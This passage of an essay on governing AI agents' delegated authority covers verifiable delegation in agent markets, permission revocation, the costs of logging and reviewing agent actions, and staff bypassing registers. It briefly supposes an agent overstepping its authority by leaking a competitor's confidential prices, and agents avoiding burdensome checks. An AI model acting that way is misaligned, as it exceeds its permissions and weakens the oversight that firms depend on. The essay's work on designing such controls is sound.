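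Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have a wider aim. They want people and agents to delegate to one another across large markets, in which agents bid for tasks and build reputations. Before handing over a task, the delegator would agree how to verify the result. If nobody could verify it, the delegator would keep dividing the task until each part could be checked. If an agent's reputation dropped suddenly or its behaviour looked suspicious, the system would cancel its permissions all the way down the chain.

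The rule about verification would suit an ordinary firm as well as a market. A firm can easily check whether an agent has carried out the instruction "get three quotes for paper by Friday", but it cannot check "improve our supplier relations". Even when the result is verified, the agent could have overstepped its authority in getting it, for example by revealing a competitor's confidential prices.

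The paper reports no experiments. It compares the proposals with existing agent protocols and gives short examples of how engineers might extend those protocols, including a token that gives an agent read-only access to one project folder. The tests of narrower scopes and shared budgets described earlier support some components of the market, but not the market as a whole.

### The objection that recording everything does more harm than good

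Full recording can slow work down, turn review into box-ticking and drive people to work around the system. These dangers are worst when people have to make the records by hand.

Software can log an action almost instantly, so speed is mainly a problem for people. Suppose a firm has 200 grants and its agents take 20,000 actions a year. Reviewing each grant for ten minutes would take about 33 hours. Approving every action would take about 183 hours at 33 seconds each, the median time for the most informative prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. The firm should therefore let software record the actions and have people review the grants, the exceptions and a sample of the remaining actions.

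Some uses of AI don't need their own grant of authority. Holmström sees little need for a formal record when someone uses a chatbot to brainstorm or edit a memo, because the organisation has transferred no authority. Tomašev and colleagues accept that negotiating and verifying a delegation can take more effort than a short, predictable and unimportant task is worth, and would exempt such tasks. But they also expect competition to lead agents to avoid burdensome checks, so they would make some checks compulsory, for example on financial transactions and health data.

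The model of real authority predicts that reviewers who have too much to read will just tick boxes. Requiring more signatures makes this worse. A firm can instead cut the number of reviews and measure the ones that remain, by counting how often reviewers change anything and occasionally including a grant that they ought to reject. If a reviewer has confirmed 300 grants in a row without a question, the grants may all have been sound, but somebody should check.

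Workarounds are the strongest part of the objection, because they create new gaps that go unnoticed. Holmström observes that when software makes accepting an agent's output the easiest path, checking it becomes the "slower, socially awkward, and economically disfavored option". Staff will avoid a register for the same reason if it takes three days to approve a new agent and sharing a password takes a minute. The register has to be the quickest way to get access, because forbidding shared passwords will not be enough. For example, it could issue a working login as soon as an authorised manager completes a short form with safe limits already filled in.

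The work all this requires of an organisation over several years is harder to estimate. Buiting leaves open whether the extra work of the CGI design is in proportion to its benefits. A firm could find out on a small scale by registering the grants for one department's agents for six months, recording the hours spent, and counting both the gaps it finds and the actions that bypassed the register.
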